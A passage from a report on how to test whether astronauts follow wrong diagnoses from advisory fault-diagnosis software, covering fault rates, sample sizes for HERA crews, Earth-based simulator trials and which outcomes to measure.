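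### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would first have to make faults rare. At the station's rate of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, about four out of five 45-day missions would have none. If every HERA crew followed the first mission's plan, each person faced 12 scenarios in 45 days, nearly 60 times the station's rate. People who expect a fault every few days stay alert and in practice, but a crew on a long, quiet flight may not.

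The software would also have to make believable mistakes sometimes. The most useful mistakes would come from its real weaknesses, such as a cause missing from its knowledge graph or a sensor that keeps sending an old value. Researchers could not do this often with the same participant, because people in AutoCAMS who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow a later mistake. Only the response to the first mistake gives a clean measurement.

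This makes it difficult to test enough people. Suppose 93 percent of people diagnose a fault correctly without help, and 57 percent do so when the software misleads them, as in the first AutoCAMS experiment. Researchers would need about 22 people in each group, with and without the software, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If wrong advice lowered the trained group's score only to 80 percent, they would need about 107 in each group.

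| Correct with wrong advice, against 93% without help | Participants needed | HERA crews, if people work alone | Years at four crews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 44 | 11 | About 3 |
| 80% | 214 | 54 | About 13 |

These figures are minimums because crew members who live together will discuss the software, so their results are not fully independent. If they diagnose the fault as a team, each crew counts as one subject, and the times rise to 11 years and more than 50 years. Any advisory software would be obsolete long before such a test ended.

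A more practical plan would use simulators on Earth to give many trained controllers and astronauts a single wrong diagnosis each and measure how often they follow it. A smaller number of long missions could then test whether experts follow wrong diagnoses more often after weeks of isolation and correct advice. HERA's 45-day missions could begin to test this, but they are much shorter than a journey to Mars. Researchers should compare features that later assistants could share, such as showing the raw readings before the diagnosis, so that the results remain useful when the software changes.

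The comparison group, working without the assistant, should have the best ordinary help available, including an emergency chart and delayed advice from Earth. Otherwise the test may again show only that software is better than a manual. Time to resolve the fault is a poor main measure, because a crew that immediately accepts a wrong diagnosis may look efficient. Researchers should record whether the crew chose the right repair, how long the cabin air stayed outside its limits, and whether anyone checked the evidence before acting.
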